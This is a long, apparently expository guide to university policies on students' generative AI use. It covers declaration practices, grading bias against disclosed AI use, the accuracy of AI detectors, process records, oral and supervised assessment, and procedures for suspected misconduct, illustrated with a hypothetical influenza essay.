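| Submitted work must be the student's own | 93 | 831 |
| Don't give AI sensitive or confidential information | 92 | 1,344 |
| Don't generate content with AI | 91 | 990 |
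| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | 1,121 |
| Unacceptable use has academic consequences | 87 | 827 |
| Passing off AI content as one's own is dishonest | 77 | 329 |

Instructor approval is the only rule that appears at every university. The other counts are easy to misread because many documents offer instructors a choice of sample statements. At least 81 universities have some wording that forbids generating content and some that permits particular uses. The median university had six documents from four kinds of office, so a student may have to read several pages to learn what is allowed. The universities all came from a national ranking, and less prestigious ones may have different policies.

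The rule that work must be "your own" is among the least helpful. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), which reports on surveys and focus groups with students, found at least five interpretations of the phrase. Some students think the ideas have to be theirs, others think the writing does, and others apply the rule to the finished essay but not to how they produced it. A student who writes an essay from a chatbot's outline could therefore be following the rule under one interpretation but not under another.

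### How students and instructors react to the wording

Mehreen and colleagues also interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors, who each chose three or four of the nine rules to discuss. Both groups chose disclosure most often.

The rules on penalties and on passing off AI work as one's own made some students want to hide their AI use. One graduate student said of the passing-off rule, "I pretend not to use it," expecting instructors to see anyone who admitted using AI as lazy and to mark them down. The approval rule had a similar effect on a student who didn't ask for approval because they feared being refused while classmates kept using AI.

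Students reacted better to the rule that they are responsible for errors in AI output, which they largely accepted. Several already checked the output. Another student described an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for correct citations, which made acknowledging AI use feel routine.

The rules also differ in how much work they create for instructors. One instructor thought individual approval was reasonable in principle but impractical with 200 students. Another had watched colleagues with complete bans spend a lot of time trying to identify AI use, meeting students and reporting cases. Accountability adds little work, because an instructor can mark down a false claim without finding out where it came from. Disclosures are quick to read, but four instructors complained that they can reduce very different uses to one uninformative sentence.

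Forty interviews can't show how common these reactions are. They also can't show how much different wording would change them, because the researchers didn't compare similar students who were given different versions of a rule. A student who says a threatening rule made them hide their AI use might have hidden it under a friendlier rule too. A university could test this by varying the wording between sections of a course and comparing students' declarations with the results of an anonymous survey.

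Accountability also can't replace a rule on what is allowed, since it doesn't tell students whether AI may draft a paragraph. Schneider (2025), in *The Hidden Curriculum of AI Syllabus Statements*, recommends saying which activities students must do without AI and why, and where they can ask for guidance without risk. For the influenza essay, an instructor might write:

> AI may explain terms and point out problems in your draft. It may not write or rephrase your sentences, because this course teaches you to build an argument in your own words. At the end, say what you used it for. Permitted use won't lower your mark, but you are responsible for every claim and source. If you aren't sure whether something is allowed, you can ask me without getting into trouble.

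### Five ways to declare AI use

Universities use "declaration", "disclosure" and "acknowledgement" almost interchangeably for a student's written statement of which AI tools they used and for what. The statement can take several forms. The estimates of effort in the table are rough.

| Form | Effort for the student | What the marker learns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick box | Seconds | Whether the student admits to any use | Treats a grammar check and an AI-written essay alike |
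| Short statement | A minute or two | The tool and its main purpose | Often too vague to show what AI contributed |
| Structured account | About ten minutes, or longer without notes | Which stages AI helped with, how much, and what the student did with the output | Relies on memory, and students may fill it in mechanically |
| Marked-up text | High, because the student has to keep track of passages while writing | Which passages contain AI wording | Misses ideas and outlines, and becomes unclear once the student rewrites a passage |
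| Full transcript | Low for one chat, high for several tools | What the student asked in the chats submitted | Takes a long time to read and can leave out other chats |

Some standard declarations give the marker even less information than a tick box. The sample in Cairnmillar Institute's *Student Guide to AI* (2026) has students declare that "where" they used AI, they have identified the sections it influenced. Students can sign this whether or not they used AI, so the signature alone doesn't show which students did.

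For most essays, a structured account of AI use seems the best compromise. *Structuring Transparency* (Micallef and Petrovska, 2026) presents two forms for computer science students at Swansea University, one for writing and one for code. The writing form has six categories: planning, generating text, research, revision, visual content, and feedback. For each, students say whether and how much they used AI, briefly explain how they used it, and give example prompts. "Minor" use means once or a few times for a limited part of the task. "Moderate" means repeatedly, but with the important decisions and content still the student's own. "Extensive" means the work would be significantly different without AI.

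The form's categories usefully separate planning from generating text, but "revision" covers both spelling checks and rephrasing. An instructor who allows one and forbids the other should split that row. Micallef and Petrovska haven't yet tested whether their forms produce more honest or more informative answers.

Carnegie Mellon University requires complete prompt histories in some courses, according to Kohli in *Disclosure or Disarray?*. But a student can submit an innocent conversation about sources and leave out the one in which another chatbot wrote the essay. Reading 100 transcripts is also a lot of work for a marker. EDUCAUSE Review's *From Prompt to Practice* proposes that students who use more AI should document more, which is more sensible.

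Students also need to know which uses of AI are too small to declare. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), even researchers were unsure what to disclose in their papers and asked for a clear threshold. Some preferred general statements because they worried about readers' reactions. An instructor can set the threshold by adopting Yeshiva's exemption for spelling and grammar underlines in a word processor and requiring students to declare anything they ask a chatbot to do.

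Here is a useless declaration for the influenza essay:

> I used ChatGPT to help with this essay.

A useful one for the same essay might read:

> I used ChatGPT in October and November. Before choosing my question, I asked it what historians disagree about. I found the sources through the library and read all of them. When I had a full draft, I asked ChatGPT to point out up to three places where my evidence didn't support my claim. One comment was that I had ignored differences between the two cities' populations, so I looked up the census figures and rewrote page 4. I ignored the other two comments, which were about style. None of the chatbot's wording is in the essay.

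The short declaration could describe a student who asked ChatGPT one question about 1918 or one who had it write everything. The longer declaration lets the marker compare each use with the rules. It also contains most of what Aspen University expects in a complete disclosure: the tool and, if known, its version, the dates, the purpose, and how the student checked, changed or rejected the output.

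However, a student could have invented the whole account, or had a chatbot write it. Chahna Gonsalves of King's Business School in London, who has studied declarations, told Kohli that there is no real way to verify them and that students have no compelling reason to be truthful. Even an honest declaration doesn't make the mark valid. Times Higher Education's *Four common arguments acknowledging AI use and why they are wrong* points out that a student could generate an entire assignment and acknowledge it.

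### Why students don't declare

Gonsalves studied coursework with a compulsory AI declaration on the cover sheet. According to Micallef and Petrovska, 74% of students didn't complete it. Kohli instead gives 74% as the share of students who had used AI and didn't declare it. The difference matters because some students who left the form blank may not have used AI. On either account, the compulsory form failed to collect most of the declarations it was meant to.

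In interviews, students gave these reasons for not declaring AI use: fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement, and what other students did. They saw the declaration form as close to an admission of plagiarism.

In later research, a languages student expressed the same fear, telling Wonkhe's researchers that one reason for avoiding AI was that declaring it might affect the mark. A postgraduate received conflicting advice from tutors, including encouragement to use AI as a guide, and then had to sign a statement that they hadn't used it. A student who had followed that encouragement could not truthfully sign.

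Permission may not be enough to make students open about AI use. Schneider, who teaches at NorQuest College in Canada, asked a class that was allowed to use AI whether anyone was considering it for their assignments, and only one student raised a hand. Some of the others may not have been interested.

Students may also have reason to expect suspicion. According to a summary from the University of Economics – Varna, a study by Vetter and colleagues found that students who disclose AI use are more likely to face accusations than those who hide it. This could be because disclosure attracts suspicion, or because students who disclose AI use also use it more.

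*Students' intentions to truthfully declare generative AI use in higher education assessment* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 466 students in China who had declared AI use before. Students viewed honest declarations more favourably if they thought an instructor would probably discover undeclared use, and less favourably if they thought an honest declaration would expose improper use. These findings fit common sense, but the survey measured intentions at a single point in time. Some of the statistical estimates are also implausibly large, which suggests that the questions overlapped too much to separate their effects.

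Liu and colleagues usefully distinguish between using AI within the rules and being honest about it. A student can fail to declare grammar corrections that the instructor allows, or openly declare that AI wrote a section where its use was forbidden. A policy needs to deal with both cases, and treating every missing declaration as proof of cheating would be unfair to a student who only forgot a form. Loughborough University likewise cautions that students may misunderstand or forget the requirement, or deliberately hide their AI use.

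### Whether markers give declared work lower grades

Some markers penalise AI use that the rules allow. Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson interviewed 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics 'marking students down' when they suspect AI use* (2025). One suggested that a student who produced equally good work without AI deserved a higher grade. Academics changed their minds when the interviewers pointed out that the guidelines allowed declared use. Humanities lecturers were more likely to penalise it.

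Experiments can separate the effect of declaring AI use from the quality of the work by having different people rate the same text with and without a declaration. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) did this with articles by crowdworkers who had different amounts of AI help. Each participant rated six articles, and some were told how the writers had used AI. Disclosure lowered average ratings, especially when AI had generated content, and often made people disagree more about the same article. Participants who were confident in their own writing were more likely to lower their ratings. This is a little worrying for students, since many of their markers will be confident writers.

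*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. Authenticity probably matters more in a poem than in a laboratory report, so the penalty may be smaller in some subjects.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied a higher-stakes setting and found that admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed to be AI-generated. But that programme prohibited AI and the officers were acting on suspicion, so the finding is weak evidence about how a student who declares a permitted use would be treated.

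Coursework markers differ from most of these raters because they usually have criteria to follow. Liu and colleagues cite one study of second-language writing assessment that also found lower ratings when students' AI use was disclosed. But LSE's *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* found no statistically significant difference in two courses between the grades of students who declared AI use and those who declared none. This doesn't rule out bias, because AI might have improved the work while markers took marks off for its use.

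AI systems that mark coursework may have a different bias. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), language models rated work about the same whether or not the author declared help with writing, code or research, but every model penalised work that listed an AI as its author.

Students' fear of a lower mark is therefore reasonable, although none of these studies gives a good estimate of how many marks a student would lose by honestly declaring AI use in a typical course.

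### Making it safer to be honest

The most direct remedy is to promise students that permitted AI use won't lower their mark. Students who advised on Independent Higher Education's *Student Advisory Board AI Project Report* said they had been told to declare AI use but not how it would affect assessment. An instructor can make this promise in one sentence, but every marker on the course has to keep it. Keeping declarations separate from the work until markers have given a provisional mark can help them do so.

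A reasonable objection to this promise is that a student may get marks for something AI did, such as organising the essay. Luo and Dawson suggest that a marker may take marks off for AI use if, and only if, it prevented the student from showing that they had met the learning outcome. That is a good test for designing an assignment, but it is unfair to apply it after telling students that the use was allowed. Before students start, the instructor should either forbid them from using AI to organise the essay or remove organisation from the marking criteria.

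A promise about permitted AI use doesn't protect a student who declares a forbidden use. Full immunity would let students submit AI-written essays as long as they declared them. But Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne told Kohli that punishing only the students who admit AI use gives an advantage to those who lie, and she argues that a declaration shouldn't be the only basis for a penalty.

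Another remedy is to have every student fill in the same form, with "I did not use AI" as one of the answers. Students who declare AI use would then not stand out, and a blank form would no longer have to be read as "none". The King's declaration was already compulsory, so the submission page would also have to reject work without one. This would remove the blanks, but some students might give false answers instead. The form should therefore come with the promise about marks, and it should ask how students used AI instead of asking them to confirm that the work is theirs.

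Instructors could also declare their own AI use. Marc Watkins of the University of Mississippi wants students, teachers and administrators all to declare it in a consistent way, according to Academica Group's *The case for normalizing AI disclosure in postsecondary education*. An instructor might write, "I used AI to draft the quiz questions and checked each one myself." This would show students what a good declaration looks like and that their instructor makes them too.

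Not all instructors want to declare their own AI use. One participant in *AI Academy* (2025), a study of AI training for instructors, thought it might be justified but worried about giving the impression that teachers just press buttons. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), some teachers expected students to dismiss feedback if they knew AI was involved. But the only student participant accepted AI wording that reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, and objected to feedback that a teacher had pasted in without reading. So it is probably better for instructors to explain what they checked than just to say they used AI.

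No study described here tests whether any of these remedies makes students more honest. The promise and the universal form most directly address the reasons students give, and both require little to put in place.

### Declaring AI use and citing AI

A declaration describes how a student used AI throughout an assignment, while a citation identifies the source of particular words, images or other material in it. A student who asked a chatbot for feedback and used none of its text has AI use to declare but usually doesn't need a citation. A student who quotes a chatbot's answer in an essay about chatbots needs a citation, and also a declaration if the course requires one.

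In APA style, which is common in the social sciences, a reference lists the company as the author, followed by the year, the tool's name, a description in brackets and the web address. Cairnmillar's example names OpenAI as the author of ChatGPT and describes it as a "Large language model". Schneider's reference for Google's Gemini also includes the version, which is useful because the same product can give different answers after an update. Other styles arrange these details differently, so students should check the one their course uses.

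A factual claim needs a proper source, even if the student also cites a chatbot. If the influenza student gets a death rate from ChatGPT, they should cite a historical study or official record for it, and may still have to declare that they used ChatGPT to find it.

UBC's *Graduate Education and Generative AI*, guidance from its Okanagan campus, requires graduate students to quote and cite fully AI-generated material, and to say so if they paraphrased or built on an AI draft. They must also state whether AI helped them look for sources or ideas. Standard editing of their own writing, such as checking grammar or improving flow, doesn't need a citation.

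### Statements in theses

UBC's Okanagan campus also requires a statement about AI in the preface of a thesis or dissertation. Students who used generative AI in the research, drafting or preparation have to describe concisely how, and those who didn't use it have to say so. For example, a historian who used AI might write, "I used Claude to transcribe handwritten hospital records and checked every transcription against the original. I did not use generative AI to interpret the records or draft the text."

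If everyone must include a statement, examiners don't have to guess whether a student who declares nothing used AI. Later readers can also see the statement, whereas they couldn't see a private declaration to a marker. If AI transcribed the records, for example, another historian may want to check the transcriptions before relying on them.

Students need approval from their supervisor and committee to use AI for more than editing, even if they include the preface statement, and should record the agreement in writing. Unapproved use can lead to required changes or keep the thesis from going to defence, even if the student cited it properly.

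The guidance contradicts itself, because another passage requires the statement only if the student used AI. It's also unclear what a student who used AI only to improve the flow of sentences should write. UBC generally accepts editorial tools and doesn't require students to cite them, but a statement that the student didn't use AI "for any aspects of the work" would seem false. A department that copies the requirement could avoid this problem by offering a third statement: "I used AI only to correct or edit text that I had written."

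## Preventing plagiarism and authenticating honest work

A university can't always tell an honest declaration of AI use from a false one, and requiring a signature does little to help. Isley and colleagues estimate that 56% of applicants to an American master's programme in 2025 submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme made them all sign a statement that they hadn't used it. A university therefore needs other evidence of who did the work.

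The rules have to deter students from submitting work that isn't theirs and let honest students show that they did their own. Some measures do only one of these. The threat of a detector may discourage a student from submitting a chatbot's essay, but it gives a wrongly flagged student no way to show who wrote the work.

The table compares four sources of evidence.

| Means | What a good result shows | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
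|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector | The wording resembles human writing | Following up every flag | Flags human writing and permitted editing, and misses some AI writing |
| Process record | How the work took shape in a file or over several drafts | Reading time and students' privacy | Makes unusual habits look suspicious, and students can fake it |
| Oral questioning | The student understands the work | Staff time for each student | Penalises nerves and hesitant English, and a student may understand work they didn't write |
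| Supervised work | What the student can do in that room in that time | Rooms, invigilators and adjustments | Penalises slow or anxious students, and leaves out long research |

Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, separates measures that add friction from those that provide assurance. An essay question about last week's seminar adds friction because a chatbot lacks access to what was said there, but this friction fades as the tools improve. Supervision and live questioning provide assurance that depends much less on AI's current limits. Ansari places process records between the two.

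### How detectors work

An AI detector estimates from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes several kinds of detector. Some measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Others compare the probabilities that language models assign to the passage. The rest are classifiers, which learn to tell human and AI text apart from large collections of both. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram, GPTZero relies on how surprising the words are and how much that varies, while Pangram is a classifier.

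A plagiarism checker can show a copied paragraph next to the original, so the marker can see the match and the student can point to a missed reference. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors can't cite evidence of this kind. They don't find a source, so the student has only a score to dispute.

### The early bias against second-language writers

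In 2023, researchers ran seven AI detectors on essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. The detectors labelled more than half of them as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Second-language writers often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their words more predictable. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its tool showed a significant difference only on texts below its 300-word minimum.

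That result describes the tools of 2023, though it is still a common argument against detectors. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on admissions essays of 250 to 500 words and counted only its high-confidence flags. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

Other tools still do very badly. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that second-language researchers had written before ChatGPT was released, and found false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. When human editors polished the manuscripts, the AI scores rose on some detectors and fell on others. One of the study's three researchers works for the company that did the editing, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

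Whether AI detectors are biased depends on the detector. An instructor who uses the first free tool they find may be using one that flags nearly everyone. There is also anecdotal concern that detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI, but there is no good estimate of how often this happens.

### Recent accuracy tests

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing. How much AI writing they miss varies far more.

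| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: reviews, news, blogs, novels and résumés, three commercial detectors | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| Epoch AI: passages of about 500 words by professional writers, three commercial detectors | 0%, 0% and 4% | 0–1% after a simple request, 10–18% when AI imitated a particular author |
| Karr and colleagues: research abstracts from 2013–15, two commercial detectors | 0% | 3% and 16% of abstracts that AI wrote from the article |
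| *Large Language Model Turnover*: research abstracts, Pangram only | 0.02% | 26–45% of abstracts that AI rewrote, depending on the field |

The first row comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), and the third from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). In the last test, from *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the share that Pangram missed also depended strongly on which version of a language model had done the rewriting. A detector may therefore work less well if students get a new model partway through the semester.

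None of these tests used students' coursework. Epoch AI tested detectors on work by professional writers. Of the worst detector's 19 false positives, 16 were on fiction, so a creative writing course might see more errors than a history course.

### What a flag means

Suppose 1,000 students submit essays and 100 of them broke the rules by having AI write theirs. A detector catches 80 of the 100. The number of innocent students it flags depends on its false-positive rate.

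| False-positive rate | Innocent students flagged (of 900) | All students flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Fewer than 1 | About 80 | Under 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 89 | 10% |
| 4% | 36 | 116 | 31% |

At a 4% error rate, nearly a third of the accusations would be false. That rate is realistic for some products, as EdSurge (2024) reported that even companies selling detectors admitted to about 4%.

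When fewer students cheat, a larger share of those flagged are innocent. If only 20 of the 1,000 had broken the rules, the detector would catch 16 of them and, at a 1% error rate, wrongly flag about 10 innocent students. At the same rate, a student who writes 30 essays over a degree would have about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, if each error were independent. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students with a particular style, which is worse for those students.

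Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, then adjust the score at which the detector flags a text to stay within that limit. A lower limit protects more innocent students but lets more AI-written work through.

Even a perfect detector could not show on its own whether a student broke the rules, because its result depends only on the text, while a breach depends on what the instructor allowed. Karr and colleagues had a language model improve the prose of the 2013–15 abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero 38%, and neither flagged any of the originals. The flags were correct, since AI had changed the wording. But a student who polished an essay this way might be within the rules at Columbia Law School and in breach of them at Berkeley's, even though the detector score would be the same.

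This can matter more than the false-positive rate. Suppose 200 of the 900 innocent students had used AI with permission to polish their prose. At the lower of the two rates, the detector would flag 76 of them, along with 7 of the other 700 at a 1% error rate. Of the 163 flagged students, 83 would have done nothing wrong. The instructions in that test were to improve the prose, not just correct the grammar, so a course that allows only grammar correction might see fewer such flags.

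Students who set out to deceive may be flagged less often than those who use permitted help. Karr and colleagues found that software for disguising AI text got nearly all of it past both detectors. Jabarian and Imas found the detector Pangram robust to a different disguising tool, so evasion seems to depend on both the software and the detector.

Most universities with a position on detectors seem to reject them. Of the 55 policy documents in Ansari's review, 23 address detection: 16 reject detectors, 5 treat a result only as an indicator, 1 relies on preventing AI use instead, and 1, from United Arab Emirates University, requires staff to use detectors. The sample leans towards Britain and includes about ten publishers' policies, so these aren't rates for universities in general.

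A flag from an AI detector is almost no evidence of misconduct if the course allows any AI help with wording. If the course allows none, a flag from a well-tested detector is a reason to talk to the student. A department could also run anonymised essays through a detector to estimate how common AI writing is, if its data rules allow, since no student would be accused.

Markers' suspicions are no more reliable than detectors. Northeastern University cites a 2025 study by Kofinas and colleagues in which experienced graders couldn't reliably tell AI-generated work from students' own. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did better than chance, but GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays they suspected. Innocent students may be worse off if markers accuse students on instinct instead of using detectors.

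### Process records

A process record shows how a piece of work came about. The simplest is version history, such as the one in Google Docs, which shows whether a student wrote an essay over two weeks or pasted it in all at once. Tracking tools record more. In *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, Watkins describes Grammarly's Authorship, which the company first marketed to students afraid of false accusations, and Turnitin's Clarity, a paid add-on for teachers. Staged drafts are an older method, in which a student might submit a question, annotated sources, a plan and a draft on separate dates.

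A tracking tool shows when words entered a file but not where the ideas came from. A plan and annotated sources show more of the reasoning, though an instructor can't tell who wrote them. Students can fake any of these records, and Ansari notes that unsupervised records can't establish by themselves who did the thinking. Still, a genuine record is a good starting point for a conversation because it usually contains something the student can talk about, such as an argument they dropped after reading a particular article.

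Records of how students worked can also make honest work look suspicious. A student who drafts on paper or in another program may have a version history that shows one large paste. *I never knew what Provena did* (Tran, Brown and Price, 2026) describes a programming course in which a plagiarism check on students' keystroke logs marked nearly every file as suspicious because everyone had pasted in the starter code for the assignments.

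Tran and colleagues surveyed students in another programming course, where a tool called Provena recorded keystrokes and edits. Of the 73 students in the analysis, 70% would be happy to keep using it if it had no bugs, and 67% thought it made grading fairer. About half said it deterred them from getting unauthorised help, but 60% still believed that classmates got such help fairly often.

Students' most common worry about Provena was that it might mistake their normal habits for cheating (50%). Fewer felt pressured by the recording (22%) or less willing to experiment because of it (14%). One student wanted to make their programming "less messy", although the tool is designed on the assumption that learners' work will be messy. Fewer than half of the class answered, and one of the researchers designed Provena. The instructors also never used the logs to accuse anyone, and students might be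 less relaxed about a tool that had led to penalties.

Some writing teachers object to tracking as surveillance. Watkins worries that writers who know they may be watched will choose simple words over ones they find hard to spell. Mills, in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, thinks tracking is justified and presents it to students as a more flexible version of writing in class. She would also accept other evidence and make exceptions for students with disabilities. The University of Michigan describes a less intrusive option, a tool that turns a document's edit history into a report while the student keeps control of the data.

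Reading the records takes a lot of time. At five minutes each, 300 records would take 25 hours, and most would show nothing of interest. It is more sensible for students to keep a record that they can use if a question comes up:

> Keep your notes and drafts until marks are final. You may use them to show how you worked. An incomplete record is not evidence of misconduct.

The last sentence protects students who wrote on paper, because without it a measure meant to help honest students could become another reason to suspect them.

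### Oral questioning

Oral questioning tests whether students can explain and defend what they submitted. Ipeirotis and Rizakos began using it at New York University after students submitted thoughtful written projects but often couldn't explain a single decision in them (*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, 2026).

Good questions are about choices the student made in their own work. For the influenza essay, an examiner could ask, "Why did you compare these two cities?" and follow with, "What would you expect to find if the newspapers had made no difference?" A student could answer "What happened in 1918?" without having read the essay. Examiners should score every student against the same criteria. They should also follow up weak answers, because students can prepare for the first question but rarely for the third.

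An oral defence can show that a student understands an essay, but not that the student wrote it, because a student could study a chatbot's essay carefully enough to defend it. Some instructors accept this. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes one who required an oral defence after a written critique, so that students had to understand both the paper they critiqued and their own argument, whether or not they had used AI. This approach suits a course on medical technology, but not one that teaches students to write.

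A student's poor explanation of their work doesn't prove cheating. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain their own code. An instructor can fairly give a low mark for a poor explanation if understanding is a learning outcome, but should have more evidence before accusing the student of cheating.

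Sarne and colleagues tested such questioning on 247 students in an operating systems course in Israel, who could use AI to write their programs. Each student then had 16 minutes in a recorded room to type answers to three questions from an AI examiner about specific lines of their code. Their scores on the questions had no detectable correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07) but a moderate one with their average grade across the degree (0.42). Scores on the course's automated tests were nearly all at the top of the scale, so they distinguished very little between students.

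This is good evidence that questioning students reveals something their code no longer shows. It is less clear what that is, because the same students might do well in any exam. The study also didn't compare the AI's marks with human examiners' marks.

The main obstacle to orals is staff time. A ten-minute oral for each of 300 students takes 50 hours, before scheduling, notes and breaks. Sarne and colleagues cite a course of 628 students in which giving each student two five-minute orals took about 180 staff hours, although the conversations add up to only 105. At that ratio, the orals for 300 students would take about 86 hours.

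Questioning a random sample of students takes less staff time. If staff question 10% of the 300 students on each of four assignments, they hold 120 conversations, which take 20 hours, and about 34% of students are questioned at least once. But a student who cheats on only one assignment has a 90% chance of not being questioned about it. Sampling may deter some students from cheating, but it doesn't make most marks more trustworthy.

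Staff could instead question every student once, on one of the four assignments, which would take 50 hours. They would draw the assignment after the last deadline so that nobody knows beforehand which one to prepare. However, students may have forgotten an essay from three months earlier. Either way, staff should tell students that the draw is random and not a sign of suspicion, and should use a random number generator to make it. When Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their AI examiner to pick one of eight case studies at random, it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams.

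AI examiners make it cheap to question every student. In Israel, the AI models cost an average of at most $1.37 per sitting. In New York, grading cost under a dollar per exam, and the voice system required a $99 monthly subscription. The researchers estimated that human examiners would have cost about $750 for a class of 36. However, when three AI models graded the same transcripts in the first term, they agreed exactly on only 29% of scores before being given each other's reasoning, so a person needs to check disputed results.

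Students had mixed views of the New York exam. In each of two terms, about two thirds agreed that it tested their understanding. In the first term, 83% found it more stressful than a written exam, and many complained that the AI asked several questions at once. In the second, after the researchers made this less common and changed other things, 63% found it more stressful. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI less stressful than a typical exam, while some international students knew the material but struggled to express it in English under pressure. Typing answers, as in the Israeli course, might help the international students.

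### Supervised work

Supervised assessment gives the most direct evidence of what a student can do without AI, or with only the AI that the examiner allows. The University of Sydney lists many supervised formats besides the final exam, which suit different learning outcomes.

| Format | Good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam or in-semester test | Knowledge, problem-solving and short arguments | Research and revision |
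| Writing or creative task in class | Composing without help | Work that takes days |
| Practical or performance task | Laboratory, clinical and studio skills | The longer written account |
| Questions after a presentation or submission | Understanding of a longer piece of work | Whether the student could have produced it alone |
| Placement | Professional work over time | Easy comparison, since workplaces differ |

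Sydney supervised 287,000 exam and test sittings in 2024 but received 2.2 million submissions, about eight for every sitting. Staff couldn't check all of those submissions through conversations with students, because ten minutes on each would take about 367,000 hours.

Staff also have to keep out phones, smart glasses, rings and earpieces, which Sydney acknowledges is difficult. Supervising students remotely by webcam avoids the need for rooms, but Ansari reports little peer-reviewed evidence that it detects misconduct.

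Some students need extra time, a computer or a separate room, and each adjustment needs staff. In *Keeping the learning real in the AI age requires coordination*, Abrahams and McVitty (2026) report from round tables with university leaders and student representatives in Britain that supervised assessments are hard to run at scale and create problems for inclusion. Abrahams works for Studiosity, a company that sells study support to universities, but Sydney's account of the costs supports the same conclusion.

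Supervised exams can produce very different results from exams taken at home. Ansari describes a study of a compulsory course with 1,066 students over five years. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and between 2.1% and 5.7% failed. In 2025 they took it under supervision, with the same content, grading and examiner, and 18.4% failed. The change of format, rather than AI, probably explains much of the difference, because the failure rate was already below 6% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Students at home could also consult books and friends, with no invigilator present.

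A timed test can't measure everything a take-home essay can. In an hour, a student writing about influenza can interpret two newspaper extracts, but can't search an archive, discover that the obvious explanation is wrong and rewrite the argument a week later. If those skills are learning outcomes, replacing the essay with an exam makes cheating harder but leaves them unassessed. It is better to keep the essay and add a supervised task that depends on having done the essay properly.

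### A combination for one course

Suppose 300 students each write the 2,500-word influenza essay. The course aims to teach them to build an argument from historical evidence, and has 30 to 40 hours of staff time for checking that they can. The rules might read:

> Students will write three possible questions in class in week 3 and submit a one-page plan with sources in week 6. They must give the page or passage for every source they cite, and markers will check some of these. Students must keep their notes and drafts until marks are final and may use them to show how they worked, but an incomplete record is not evidence of misconduct. In the week after the deadline, students will spend 50 supervised minutes with a printed copy of their essay, explaining two of their choices and revising a paragraph in light of a new source. They must pass this task to pass the course, but those who fail it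 can have a ten-minute conversation about their essay before the mark is final. Staff will not use AI detectors on individual essays.

| Clause | Deters dishonest work | Helps an honest student |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions and plan | Yes, because a last-minute essay has to fit earlier work | Yes, with early feedback and dated evidence |
| 2. Page references | Yes, because invented sources and unsupported claims are easier to find | Yes, by showing careful use of sources |
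| 3. Notes and drafts | A little | Yes |
| 4. Supervised task | Yes, because a submitted essay alone can't earn a pass | Yes, by giving everyone the same chance to show understanding |
| 5. Conversation | No | Yes, especially if nerves or slow writing caused the failure |
| 6. No detectors | No | Yes, by preventing false flags |

Clauses 1, 2 and 4 serve both aims and apply to every student, whether or not they are under suspicion. Clause 2 also covers ordinary plagiarism, since a marker who opens the cited page will notice if the student has copied it. The other clauses mainly protect honest students from errors in the process.

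Marking the supervised task would take about 25 hours at five minutes a student. If 30 students failed it and asked for a conversation, those conversations would add 5 hours. The total of about 30 hours is much less than an oral exam for every student would take, though the course would also need rooms and invigilators.

A student who studied a chatbot's essay closely could still pass a supervised task that asked them to revise a paragraph in light of a source they hadn't seen. To do that, they would need to understand the argument and its evidence, which is a large part of what the course teaches. But the chatbot's essay would also raise their grade, so the supervised task should carry most of the marks.

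## Handling a suspected breach

Suppose a marker finds that an article cited in one of the influenza essays doesn't seem to exist. A chatbot may have written the whole essay, or the student may have copied one bad reference from an AI search the course allows, or got a title wrong. The university needs a procedure for finding out which of these happened without treating the student as guilty in the meantime.

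| Step | What the policy must decide | Error to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Which signs justify an inquiry | Investigating honest students because of how they write |
| First conversation | How formal it is, and whether staff may use what the student says | Turning a misunderstood answer into a confession |
| Evidence | What staff may ask for and what they must share | Making students prove their innocence |
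| Decision | How strong the evidence must be, and who weighs it | Accepting weak evidence because nothing contradicts it |
| Penalty | How to distinguish small breaches from large ones | Punishing a forgotten form like an essay written by AI |
| Appeal | Who hears it | Letting people review their own decisions |

### What raises suspicion

At Australian Catholic University (ACU), staff relied on Turnitin's AI detector. Bergin (2025) reported for ABC News that the university had accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in 2024. About 90% of the cases involved AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). Tania Broadley, ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. ACU stopped using the detector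 in March 2025.

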